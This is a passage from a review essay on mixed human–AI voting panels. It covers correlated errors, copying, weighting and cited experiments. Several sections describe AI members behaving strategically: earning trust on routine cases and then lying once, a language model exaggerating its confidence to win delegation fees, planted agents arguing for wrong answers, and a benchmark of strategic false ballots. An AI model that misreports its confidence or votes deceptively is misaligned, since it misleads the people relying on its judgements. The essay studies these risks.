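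Li and Hai prove that a higher $\kappa$ never calls for fewer approvals, whatever the pattern of errors. Correlation between errors weakens the strictest and the most lenient rules. A rule that requires all five approvals accepts only 0.1% of bad proposals if the members' errors are independent, but 25% if they coincide fully. A rule that requires one approval rejects almost no good proposals if errors are independent, but 20% if they coincide fully.

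To test the model, Li and Hai had 28 language models vote on 1,557 items with known answers. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether an arithmetic solution contained a planted mistake, whether a program contained a bug, and whether an answer repeated a common misconception. Each model voted on every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes.

Repeat runs of one model were almost perfectly correlated, with a median estimate of 1.00, so a majority of three runs was hardly better than a single run. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, though the gap was larger for some pairs. After Li and Hai adjusted for ability and task, models from the same family were not clearly more alike in their errors than models from different families. This weakens the case for giving each model family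 one vote to counter shared errors, though the rule would still limit the effect of copies.

The correlation remained high among more capable models. It averaged 0.78 on misconceptions for eight models that companies offer as online services, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Letting these models reason step by step made no clear difference, but it reduced the correlation among eleven open models on misconceptions and on claims checked against evidence.

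Li and Hai estimated accuracies and correlations from half of the items and used them to choose thresholds for committees on the other half, with $\kappa$ ranging from 0.25 to 4. Majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Choosing the threshold based on how bad each kind of error is, while treating errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlations as well reduced it to 50.77. About 82% of the improvement therefore came from weighing the two kinds of error, which a group can do without estimating correlations. A group that considers both kinds about equally bad would probably gain less. When the committee consisted only of runs of one model, the best threshold reduced the loss by only 2%.

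Enlarging the committees from 3 models to 25 reduced the loss from majority voting on three of the tasks but slightly increased it on arithmetic, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing. All the test items came from standard benchmarks, and no people voted, so the figures don't show how often people and AI systems make the same mistakes.

### A person, an AI system and a second person

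In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI system. The result is the same as a majority vote among the three, because the second person's vote could not change the outcome when the first person and the AI system agree. If all three are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the procedure is right 89.6% of the time, the same as Condorcet's three judges.

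A panel with an AI member needs less human work. A second person is called only when the first person and the AI system disagree, which happens in 32% of cases, so the panel needs an average of 1.32 human judgements per case. Asking three people every time takes 3. A fairer comparison is with three people who call on the third only to settle a disagreement, which would take 2.32 judgements on average. The panel with the AI member needs exactly one fewer human judgement per case than that.

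An AI member can add more than a third person if people tend to make the same mistakes. The paper models this with one leader whom the others sometimes copy. Suppose three people are each right 80% of the time, but the second and third copy the first half the time and otherwise judge independently. Their majority is right only 82.4% of the time. Replacing one of the copiers with an independent AI system that is right 75% of the time raises this to 84%. A group that chose its members by individual accuracy alone would keep the third person instead. Even an AI system that is right just 65% of the time would add as much as the third person.

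The paper then applies the procedure to six existing sets of human and AI judgements. The last column gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over a majority vote of three people.

| Task | Cases | People | AI system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | Neural network | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 | Neural network | 8.5 |
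| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | Neural network | 7.9 |
| Whether a defendant will be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | Logistic regression | 2.3 |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | Time-series model | 10.4 |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | Language model | 4.5 |

The procedure also beat majority votes of up to 15 people on every task, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a three-person majority vote that stops early. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more correlated with one another than with the AI system's. The exception was the rearrest dataset, where the gain was smallest.

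On all six tasks, however, the AI system was more accurate alone than in the group, even for rearrest, where it was a simple formula that used only the defendant's age and number of earlier crimes. These datasets therefore support adding an AI system to a group of people, but on accuracy alone they favour using the AI system without the group. The paper gives other reasons for keeping the human votes, such as accountability, public trust and the risk of unexpected failures. Only the skin cancer judgements came from specialists. Researchers recruited most of the other participants online, and experts might have improved the group's accuracy more.

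Overall accuracy can also hide missed cancers, the most serious error. Only 20 of the 100 skin lesions in each set were melanomas, so a rule that called every lesion benign would be right 80% of the time and miss every cancer. A clinic can guard against this by changing how strong the signs of cancer must be before the AI system votes "cancer". That diagnosis needs the agreement of only one of the two people if the system always votes "cancer", and of both if it never does. Settings in between give intermediate rules. In every dataset, at least one setting caught more true cases than a human majority and raised fewer false alarms.

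These gains come from combining judgements that people and AI systems had already made separately. In live use, the second person would know that the first person and the AI system had disagreed, and might judge differently. The first person might also see the AI system's answer before giving their own.

### Copying and blind voting

Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulates what happens when members see an answer before they vote. One AI system proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question and three others review it. The four then decide by majority, with a coin toss for ties. Each system is right 90% of the time on its own. On 10% of questions, the four are always either all right or all wrong. On the rest, their errors are independent. A reviewer who sees the proposal copies it with a fixed probability and otherwise reports its own judgement.

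| | No copying | Reviewers copy 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Reviewers all approve a wrong proposal | 10.1% | 59.6% |
| The majority is wrong | 3.52% | 9.64% |

With this much copying, the committee looks more united but is hardly more accurate than the proposer alone, who is wrong 10% of the time. Under blind voting, reviewers have nothing to copy, so the error rate stays at 3.52% however strong their tendency to copy. Blind voting doesn't remove the errors that the systems share from the start.

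The results depend on Wang's assumption that copying adds no information. But a reviewer might defer only when the proposer seems better informed, in which case seeing the proposal could help. Wang chose the 80% rate for illustration and did not measure it, so researchers would need to test AI systems to learn how strongly they conform.

The final votes may not show whether members copied each other. Wang describes one proposer and one reviewer, each right 90% of the time. In the first version, they never copy, but a single chance draw decides whether both are right on 80% of questions, and separate draws decide the rest. In the second, they err independently, but the reviewer copies the proposer's vote 80% of the time. Both versions produce the same pattern of votes, with 3.6% disagreement. If the reviewer voted blind, without seeing the proposer's vote, disagreement would stay at 3.6% in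 the first version and rise to 18% in the second. A group that wants to know why its members agree therefore has to collect at least some votes blind.

Copying also undermines any procedure that asks for another opinion only after a disagreement. In a hybrid confirmation tree where the AI system and both people are each 80% accurate, the group without copying consults the second person in 32% of cases and is right 89.6% of the time. If the first person sees the AI system's answer and copies it half the time, those figures fall to 16% and 84.8%. An organiser might mistake the fall in disagreements for a sign that the procedure was working better.

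Wang also searched for the most accurate arrangement within a fixed budget, assuming that people are right 80% of the time, AI systems are right 90% of the time, and an AI judgement costs a quarter as much as a human one. In the model, reviewers who could see a proposal copied it half the time. If the AI systems' errors were independent, the best arrangement was an AI proposer with six blind AI reviewers. If their errors coincided fully, the best arrangement was a human proposer, one blind AI reviewer and a second person to settle disagreements. This is the hybrid confirmation tree, which is right 92.8% of the time by the formula for two people and an AI member. So people can be worth including even when each is less accurate than the AI system, as long as their errors are independent of its errors.

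### Equal weights and earned weights

If some members are more accurate than others, the group could give them more weight. Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, and Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, start from the same classical result. For a choice between two options with independent errors, a member who is right with probability $p_i$ should have the weight

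$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With natural logarithms, this gives a weight of 1.39 to a person who is right 80% of the time and 2.20 to an AI member who is right 90% of the time. On a panel of two such people and the AI member, any two members still outweigh the third, so the result is the same as with equal weights. If the AI member is right 95% of the time, its weight is 2.94, more than the two people's combined 2.77. The best weights for accuracy then let the AI member decide every case, and the people's votes never affect the result.

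The formula can favor the much less likely answer when errors are correlated. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen are each right 80% of the time, and the two AI members are copies that are right 90% of the time and always agree. Counted separately, the copies have a combined weight of 4.39 and outvote the three people, who have 4.16. But the second copy adds no evidence, so if the people are independent and all vote against the copies, the odds are about 7 to 1 that the people are right.

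Accuracy is also hard to estimate. A judge whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score 70% or 90% on 20 cases, giving a weight of 0.85 or 2.20. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites earlier research in which equal weights did surprisingly well against more sophisticated schemes, partly because a simple majority requires no estimates. Equal weights are probably safer for a new panel, but a panel that gets prompt feedback on thousands of cases can estimate accuracy much better.

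Liu and Etesami study committees of language models that adjust members' voting weights as feedback arrives. They also consider keeping votes equal but dropping weak members. If errors are independent, they prove, the best equal-vote committee always consists of the most accurate members, up to some cut-off. In the earlier example of three members at 80% and two at 60%, the best committee would leave out the two at 60%. Both methods require knowing which answers were right, and most essays have no answer key.

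Manfredi proposes a test before the vote instead. Members write multiple-choice questions about the issue, review one another's questions and answer a random selection of them. Their scores then set the weights of their votes, within fixed limits. Manfredi proves that when members differ in competence, giving more weight to the more competent strengthens the average signal in favour of the right answer. Unequal weights can also increase the noise, so the proof doesn't guarantee a more accurate decision, but accuracy did improve in the cases Manfredi calculated. The method assumes that members who know the facts also tend to judge well, but an AI member could excel at the quiz without being equally good at the decision.

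In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) used a weighted combination of physicians' and language models' diagnoses of written case descriptions. They found that mixed groups of physicians and models were the most accurate. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites this work as evidence that pooling succeeds when people and AI systems make different mistakes, but notes that the weighting required a lot of training data.

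Earned weights give members a new reason to misreport. Manfredi leaves manipulation of the test out of the analysis and assumes that members vote sincerely. But a member could, for example, build up weight on routine cases and then use it to misreport on a case the member cares about. A member who has been right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60 and can outvote Ana, Ben and Chen together. A record of honest votes doesn't protect the group, because the member needs to lie only once.

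A member could also earn weight by copying. Suppose four members would each be right 80% of the time if they judged independently. If one of them instead copies the majority of the other three, that member will be right 89.6% of the time, and the formula will give them more weight than any of the colleagues who supplied the information. Without an answer key, a group might measure accuracy by how often a member agrees with the others, which rewards copying directly. In Manfredi's procedure, members could write questions that favour what they already know. An AI member's operator could train it on likely test questions, or enter many versions and keep the one with the best score.

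Blind voting prevents members from copying votes on the current case, and limiting each member's weight reduces what they can gain by saving up influence. A group could also calculate weights from cases of similar difficulty and importance, so that a good record on easy cases would count for little on a hard one. Even with these measures, a member who has earned a good record can still lie on the most important cases.

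## Tests of AI systems as voters

To lie on an important case, an AI member would have to work out which false report would help and then submit it. Tests can show whether a system can find such a report but may reveal little about whether it would choose to submit one, because researchers usually give the system its goals.

### Finding a false vote that pays

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for strategic voting. A language model casts one of the five votes in an election. Its prompt contains a ranking of three to five options, described as its true preferences, along with the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. The benchmark covers five rules. Plurality elects the option with the most first places. The Borda rule gives an option more points the higher a ballot ranks it. Approval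 voting counts the ballots that approve each option. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and Copeland's rule scores each option by its results in head-to-head majority votes.

The elections are small enough for software to try every ballot the model could submit, which is at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved options. The software calculates the winner for each ballot and compares it with the winner under an honest ballot. In the prize example, Ana, Ben and Chen rank the projects A, B, C, and both AI members rank them C, B, A. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, A gets 6 points, B gets 5 and C gets 4. One AI member has six possible ballots, and A wins under five of them. The sixth, B, C, A, ties B with A at 6 points. The AI member then gets its second choice instead of its last if the tie-break favours B, but no ballot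 helps it if the tie-break favours A.

With these answers, researchers can count how often a model finds a gain, how often it finds the largest gain, and how often it misreports when it has nothing to gain. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to collect 9,600 responses from four model configurations, but their paper contains no results from language models. They found no peer-reviewed study that reports these rates, so it is still unknown how often AI members would find a false vote that benefits them on this task.

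The paper reports how a voter who picks ballots at random would score. This voter finds a gain in 22% of the elections that offer one and the best gain in 21%. In elections that offer none, 93% of random ballots differ from the honest one. The chance of finding a gain at random is 13% under the Borda rule and 30% under instant-runoff voting, so a model that succeeded in a quarter of instant-runoff elections would do worse than chance. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues nevertheless expect models to find instant-runoff voting harder to exploit than plurality. They cite an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit with more than 100,000 neural networks, which had trouble exploiting instant-runoff voting when they had limited information about the other votes.

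The meaning of any results will depend on the wording of the prompt. In one version, the model is asked to vote according to its true preferences. In another, it is reminded that honest voting is important for collective decisions. In two more, it is asked for the ballot that produces the best achievable winner, so a high rate of successful false votes would show that it is skilled and follows instructions, not that it is dishonest. The reminder about honesty comes closest to testing whether the model is inclined to vote honestly, because it sets no goal. Even there, the preferences come from the prompt, whereas an AI group member that grades essays has no list of preferences to consult.

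Some of the ballots that the benchmark counts as false are also harmless. Plurality counts only first choices, so a model that keeps its true first choice but shuffles the rest does not affect the result. Under approval voting, the benchmark defines the honest ballot as approving the top half of one's ranking, rounded up, but a voter who approves only a clear favourite is not really being dishonest. A low score could be misleading too, because the prompts ask only for a ballot, and a model may fail because it has no room to do the calculations.

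### Overstating confidence

Members can also misreport how sure they are. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a user who faces a series of tasks and can either do each one herself or pay an AI agent to try it. The agent knows how likely a task is to succeed and reports high or low confidence. It earns its fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user does not know how able or honest the agent is, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

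Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, so the agent would lose nothing by making a false high report.

How far a strategic agent exaggerates depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always claims high confidence. If one failure would end her trust, the agent has to weigh this round's fee against the next. Let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on the current fee, $1-\delta$ the weight on the next one, and $\rho$ the chance that a hard task succeeds. Claiming high confidence on every hard task then pays if

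$$\delta > (1-\delta)(1-\rho)$$

For $\rho = 0.15$, this means a $\delta$ above about 0.46. Below that threshold, the agent exaggerates only some of the time. The opposite lie, reporting low confidence on an easy task, can be part of an equilibrium only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role in 100 situations, which differed in the user's beliefs and in the weight on the current fee. They told the model the true chance of success, so ignorance could not explain a false report. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that would probably fail and on 98% of those likely to succeed. In situations where the theory predicts that an agent always exaggerates, the model exaggerated on 72% of hard tasks. In situations where the user would always accept a high report, the model estimated the chance of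 acceptance at 68% on average, so it seems to have underestimated her trust. A model that predicted users better might exaggerate more.

The agent's role included a fee for being chosen, so these figures show only how a model behaves when it has that incentive. In a further test with multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model estimated its chance of answering correctly. It was already overconfident outside the game, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled to 19 percentage points. When the model claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

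Nobody voted in these experiments, but a panel that gives confident members more weight would create a similar incentive for any AI member that favours a particular result. When members' errors are independent, the best weights are logarithmic, and they let an AI member that is right 95% of the time outvote two people who are each right 80% of the time. If the weights depend on stated confidence, the AI member only has to claim 95% to gain the same power. If such claims are right only 74% of the time, as in the game, and both people disagree with the AI member, the odds are between 5 and 6 to 1 that the people are right.

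Letting members claim extra weight for confidence can also make a strategy-proof rule open to manipulation. If the AI member that graded the project 82 claims three times the weight of any other member, the panel's median rises from 70 to 80, the same change that two extra copies of that member produced.

A panel could replace a member's stated confidence with the member's track record, counting a claim of 95% as 74% if such claims are right 74% of the time. This corrects the weight but does not restore the information lost when the member exaggerates. On the mathematics questions, the model's average confidence outside the game was 28.5 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Inside the game, the gap was only 13.9 points. Arghal and colleagues estimate that the measured exaggeration would eliminate 68% of what a trusting user could gain from delegating to an honest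 agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could avoid less than a third of that loss.

Forecasters are sometimes paid using a formula that gives honest probabilities the highest expected score. Arghal and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail when the forecaster has an interest in the decision. Giving every member equal weight is a simpler safeguard, but it also ignores honest confidence.

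### Pressure from other members

An AI member that starts with an honest judgement may abandon it after hearing the others. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents answer multiple-choice questions and explain their answers. They secretly instructed some of the agents to argue for a particular wrong answer. A further agent read all five responses and gave the final answer. This final agent resembles a delegate because it stands in for a user who hears only its conclusion.

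The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct. Each science question had ten options. The ambiguous questions described a situation that invites a stereotype, and the correct answer was that the text gives too little information to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, faced peers that ran on GPT-4o. In the other two columns, all the agents ran on GPT-4o.

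| Peers arguing for a wrong answer | GPT-4o, science | GPT-4o, ambiguous questions on gender | o4-mini, ambiguous questions on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 96.3 | 98.6 |
| 3 | 41.2 | 82.7 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 38.3 | 54.7 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |

One or two opponents made little difference on the ambiguous questions, but accuracy fell sharply once opponents were a majority, even with reasoning. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, got only 0.5% of the science questions right when all five peers opposed it.

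Ko and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. But following a majority can be sensible. GPT-4o answered 46.8% of the science questions correctly alone and 53.8% after reading five honest responses. The prompts also included an instruction to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so some of the apparent conformity may be obedience, and an AI member told to judge independently might conform less. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

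Ko and colleagues varied perceived expertise by changing the size of the opponents' model. The final agent saw only the opponents' arguments, not which model had written them. With three opponents, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 29.9% of a set of difficult academic questions correctly when the opponents ran on the same model. This fell to 22.6% when they ran on the 14-billion-parameter version. Opponents that ran on GPT-4o, generally a more capable model, lowered it only to 25.2%. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments are more persuasive when they come from the same model family. If so, copies of a model on a panel might reinforce one another during the discussion as well as add votes.

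Longer arguments also misled the models more. When a single opponent wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on the questions about stereotypes fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. The larger model lost about 10 points on clear questions, where the text contained the answer, but almost none on ambiguous ones, where it did not. However, when three opponents claimed expertise, cited evidence or appealed to emotion, the larger model lost up to 7 points on ambiguous questions and none on clear ones. These styles did not further lower the smaller model's accuracy, which occasionally rose slightly.

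This lets a dishonest member gain by making a false argument, which the proofs do not cover because strategy-proofness only limits the gain from a false grade. Ana cannot lower the panel's median with a false grade, but if she gives a long, misleading account of the project's faults and persuades both AI members to lower their grades to 60, the median falls from 70 to 60, as she wanted. Blind voting would prevent the AI members from seeing her account before they vote, and the group would still benefit from the other members' honest votes. If discussion has to come first, holding every member's argument to the same short length might help.

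### Voting rules and the discussion before the vote

The decision rule can also change how the discussion goes. In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024), three agents running on GPT-4o mini divided three goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent strongly preferred a different good. In each of ten rounds, the agents sent messages, proposed divisions, and voted on the proposals and the group's previous decision. Cho and colleagues ran 100 negotiations under each of six decision rules. The table gives the group's total benefit as a percentage of the maximum possible. The last column gives the worst-off agent's benefit as a percentage of the best-off agent's.

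| Rule | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Worst-off relative to best-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 34 | 48 | 88 |
| Majority | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Plurality | 79 | 77 | 58 |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 81 | 80 | 67 |
| Rankings | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Points shared among proposals | 79 | 78 | 59 |

Unanimity produced the most equal outcomes but the lowest total benefit. Under the formula Cho and colleagues used to calculate the agents' benefit, giving everyone a third of each good would have achieved about 63% of the maximum, so the agents did worse under unanimity than if they had split everything equally without talking. The most likely reason is that some groups never agreed and received nothing. The group's total benefit did not change in 93% of rounds under unanimity.

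This is weak evidence against unanimity in general, because each agent could vote for only one proposal and all three had to pick the same one. Fallback bargaining also requires everyone to accept the outcome, but it lets them accept more than one option, so deadlock is less likely.

Open disagreement was very rare. Offers of compromise became more common in later rounds, as did requests for confirmation and summaries. In a second task, the agents had no conflict of interest and hardly ever offered compromises. Each held part of the information needed to predict how a person would rate a film. Across the two tasks, messages grew 84% longer over the ten rounds, and their similarity to the previous round's messages rose to 90%. Stopping the discussion when messages contained little new information often improved the film predictions. Under majority voting, for instance, it reduced the average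 error from 0.86 to 0.78 on a five-point scale.

The agents in the trading task were effectively delegates, because somebody else had decided what each should want. Depending on the rule, they proposed a division that would improve their own position in only 19% to 35% of rounds. This measure is a little harsh, since an agent that repeats the current division also fails it, and a good division leaves little to improve. Still, Cho and colleagues conclude that the agents often made poor choices, and a person who was absent might not notice their agent giving away more than it had to. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model, so the results are more useful as a warning about how to test delegates than as a measure of what current ones do.

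### When the model chooses the rule

Sometimes people ask an AI system to combine their preferences without specifying how. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint choice. One natural rule picks the option with the highest total rating. Another picks the option whose lower rating is highest, so that neither person is very dissatisfied. These rules sit at the two ends of the range that the exponent $p$ covers in compromise programming. In one of Du's cases, they disagree:

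| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

When the users authorised the model to choose a reasonable method, GPT and Qwen picked C for this pair and Claude picked D.

Across 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed, the models recommended a single option at least 93% of the time when nobody had specified who should choose the method. When the user kept that choice, the models almost never recommended an option. They explained which option each method would favour and asked which method to use. Under the same instruction, they still recommended an option in 83% to 100% of cases where both people had the same favourite, so they were not generally reluctant to answer.

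The next table shows how often the models recommended the option with the highest total rating. In nearly all other cases, they recommended the option whose lower rating was highest. Du generated half of the cases at random and took the rest from pairs of people who had rated the same films.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, method left open | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
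| Random ratings, model authorised to choose | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, method left open | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model authorised to choose | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When Du told the models which rule to apply, they picked the correct option in all 1,500 trials, so lack of ability does not explain these differences. The models also did not follow one fixed rule of their own, since repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

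Leaving the method open therefore lets the choice of model influence the result, even if the model has no vote. It also makes the effect of a false rating harder to foresee. In Du's example, if the model compares the options by their total ratings, the first person can change the result from C to D by rating D at 10. If it compares them by the lower of their two ratings, the second person can change the result from D to C by rating B, D and E at zero. Under each rule, the person disappointed by the result can gain by lying. People who don't know which rule the model will apply can't be sure which lie would help them, but they also can't check afterwards whether the model applied a rule correctly. Naming the rule in the prompt is easy and removes the model's discretion.

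### Groups without people

None of these tests included a human member. Ko and colleagues note that AI agents might give way more readily to a majority they believe is human, which would make it easier for Ana to talk the AI members down. AI agents might instead resist people more than they resist other agents.

The user in the confidence game was a formula that updated its beliefs perfectly after every report and result. A real person may trust a confident AI system too much, or stop trusting it after one failure, and either reaction would change how much the system gains by exaggerating. Tests with simulated users cannot measure how readily people defer to an AI member.

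Compromise is also hard to study in groups whose members are not affected by the outcome. Du used film ratings from people who had rated the films separately and never had to watch one together. RoundTable's agents could vote for a division of goods, but no one received any goods. Such tests can show which outcomes AI systems vote for or recommend, but not whether people who had wanted something else would accept them.

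## Experiments with groups of people and AI members

Zheng and colleagues recruited 20 English teachers in China, most of them from middle schools, for the AESER study. The teachers worked in ten pairs, and each pair ranked three essays by American seventh-graders with AESER as the third member. The essays' official scores were close, so the order wasn't obvious. All three members ranked the essays alone before the discussion and the vote.

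AESER explained its ranking by quoting the sentences that had raised or lowered a score the most. It answered the teachers' questions by inserting such sentences into fixed templates. Software generated AESER's own questions from differences between its scores and the teachers', and the hidden operator released one after about five seconds of silence. AESER could change its vote only when the scoring model's comparison of two essays was uncertain and both teachers agreed that it should swap them.

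Nine of the ten groups ended with AESER's original ranking, but AESER had less influence than this suggests, because most of these majorities existed before the discussion began. In seven groups, one of the two teachers had already produced the same ranking as AESER, and the reported counts imply that in an eighth group both had. An immediate vote would therefore have given the same result in all eight, although in the first seven AESER's vote would have decided which teacher prevailed. In the other two groups, neither teacher began with AESER's ranking. One of these groups adopted it anyway, and in the other AESER changed its vote at the teachers' suggestion.

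The discussion also led five of the seven teachers in the minority to adopt the majority's ranking, and the other two moved closer to it. They often credited their colleague's arguments, not AESER's. But one teacher said she still disagreed after hearing her colleague and began to doubt herself only when she saw that AESER had the same ranking as her colleague. Half of the teachers said AESER was more credible because it had learned from about a thousand essays. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a teacher in the minority felt outnumbered by all the people who had marked those essays. The study had no groups of three teachers, so it can't show whether a third teacher would have had the same effect as AESER.

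### The teachers' split over an equal vote

Eight of the 20 teachers explicitly supported giving AESER an equal vote, and five strongly opposed it. Others wanted its vote to count for less, or wanted to observe it for a long time first. Eleven preferred to think of AESER as an assistant. Yet all but one disagreed with the statement that the group would have decided better without it.

Some teachers thought AESER made the process fairer because it ignored rank. One said that experienced colleagues' opinions usually carried "above 90%" of the weight, and another admitted to following senior teachers even when she disagreed. An AI member can reduce this deference to senior colleagues while adding deference to the AI. However, the teachers felt less heard by AESER than by their human colleague, and several complained that it repeated itself and didn't take in what they had said.

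Zheng and colleagues wrote the templates before language models became common in such experiments, and the scoring model could not hold a conversation. Current language models can follow a written discussion and reply in their own words without a hidden operator. This removes some of the teachers' reasons for calling AESER rigid, and it may address three opponents' doubts that an AI system could match a teacher's ability. It doesn't address one teacher's concern that a rival grade would weaken her control over her own teaching. Another opponent feared that colleagues in awe of the data would follow AESER and that its vote would then add to its influence. A more capable and fluent system could make that problem worse.

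### Judging a debate alone and in groups

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with a total of 507 people, that tested whether debates between AI systems help a less knowledgeable judge find the truth. The questions had known answers, unlike in the AESER study, where nobody could say which ranking was correct. Each judge chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject, such as American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In most of the experiments, the judge then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single AI system argued for one answer and the judge could question it.

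Some judges then discussed the debate in groups. The human-only groups had two to four people and a neutral coordinator, and talked for 3 to 10 minutes. Each mixed group had one person and two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues assigned each model one of the statements to defend and didn't tell the people who they were talking to. Afterwards, each person answered individually. The models had no vote, so they were not AI members in the sense used here.

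The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows are for groups of three that Carro and colleagues put together afterwards from people who had read the same debate.

| Procedure | At the start | After the AI arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system argues for one answer | 51.3 | 48.8 | |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
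| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |

People in the mixed groups finished with lower accuracy than those in the human-only groups, but the AI partners didn't cause the gap, because it existed before the discussion began. The percentages imply that the mixed groups included 105 people, of whom nine changed to the right answer during the discussion and six to the wrong one. In the human-only groups, six of 127 people changed to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Neither kind of discussion had a clear effect on accuracy, but average confidence rose by about five points in both. The mixed groups also provide little evidence about deference to AI systems that agree with each other, because the two models always argued for opposite answers.

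The votes came from 72 groups whose members never met as a group. After the debate, majority voting was right in 45 groups, and weighting the votes by stated confidence was right in 47. A difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting helps. The debate produced a net gain of 14 groups for both methods, so weighted voting already led by two before it.

The gain from voting is about what Condorcet's reasoning would predict. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because not all of those individuals joined a voting group, but it suggests that counting separate judgements can help as much as a discussion.

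More confident judges were right somewhat more often. Among judges who read a debate about a question before answering it, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. These judges had nothing to gain by exaggerating their confidence, but on a panel that gave confident members more votes, some might exaggerate, as the AI agent did in the confidence game.

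### Why weaker AI judges did not correct themselves

Carro and colleagues also used eight language models as judges. Without special instructions, the models were right about 80% of the time before the debate, so they had few errors to correct. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

To get judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about the general subject. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true belief instead, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. So the debate moved this model further towards the belief it had been given. Other models behaved differently. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when given false beliefs, so the paper's title is a little too general.

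The instructions may explain part of this stubbornness. They told the models to answer from an assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Unlike a mistaken person, a model that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned view rather than misjudging the arguments.

Carro and colleagues offer two further explanations. Debate probably helps most when it supplies facts that the judge lacks, and these facts were probably already in the models' training data. Some models may also have been too weak to assess the debaters' arguments, and others too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them. Discussion also led the models to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges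 drawn from different models and assigned different personalities.

### Who moves towards whom

When a group reaches agreement, its members may have met halfway, or one side may have adopted the other's position. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, measured this in a description game, varying the share of participants that were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired participants at random, and both described the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. There was no vote, and Chen and colleagues measured consensus by the average similarity of the final descriptions.

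| Share of AI agents | Consensus | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | about 0.75 | AI agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | about 0.53 | People |
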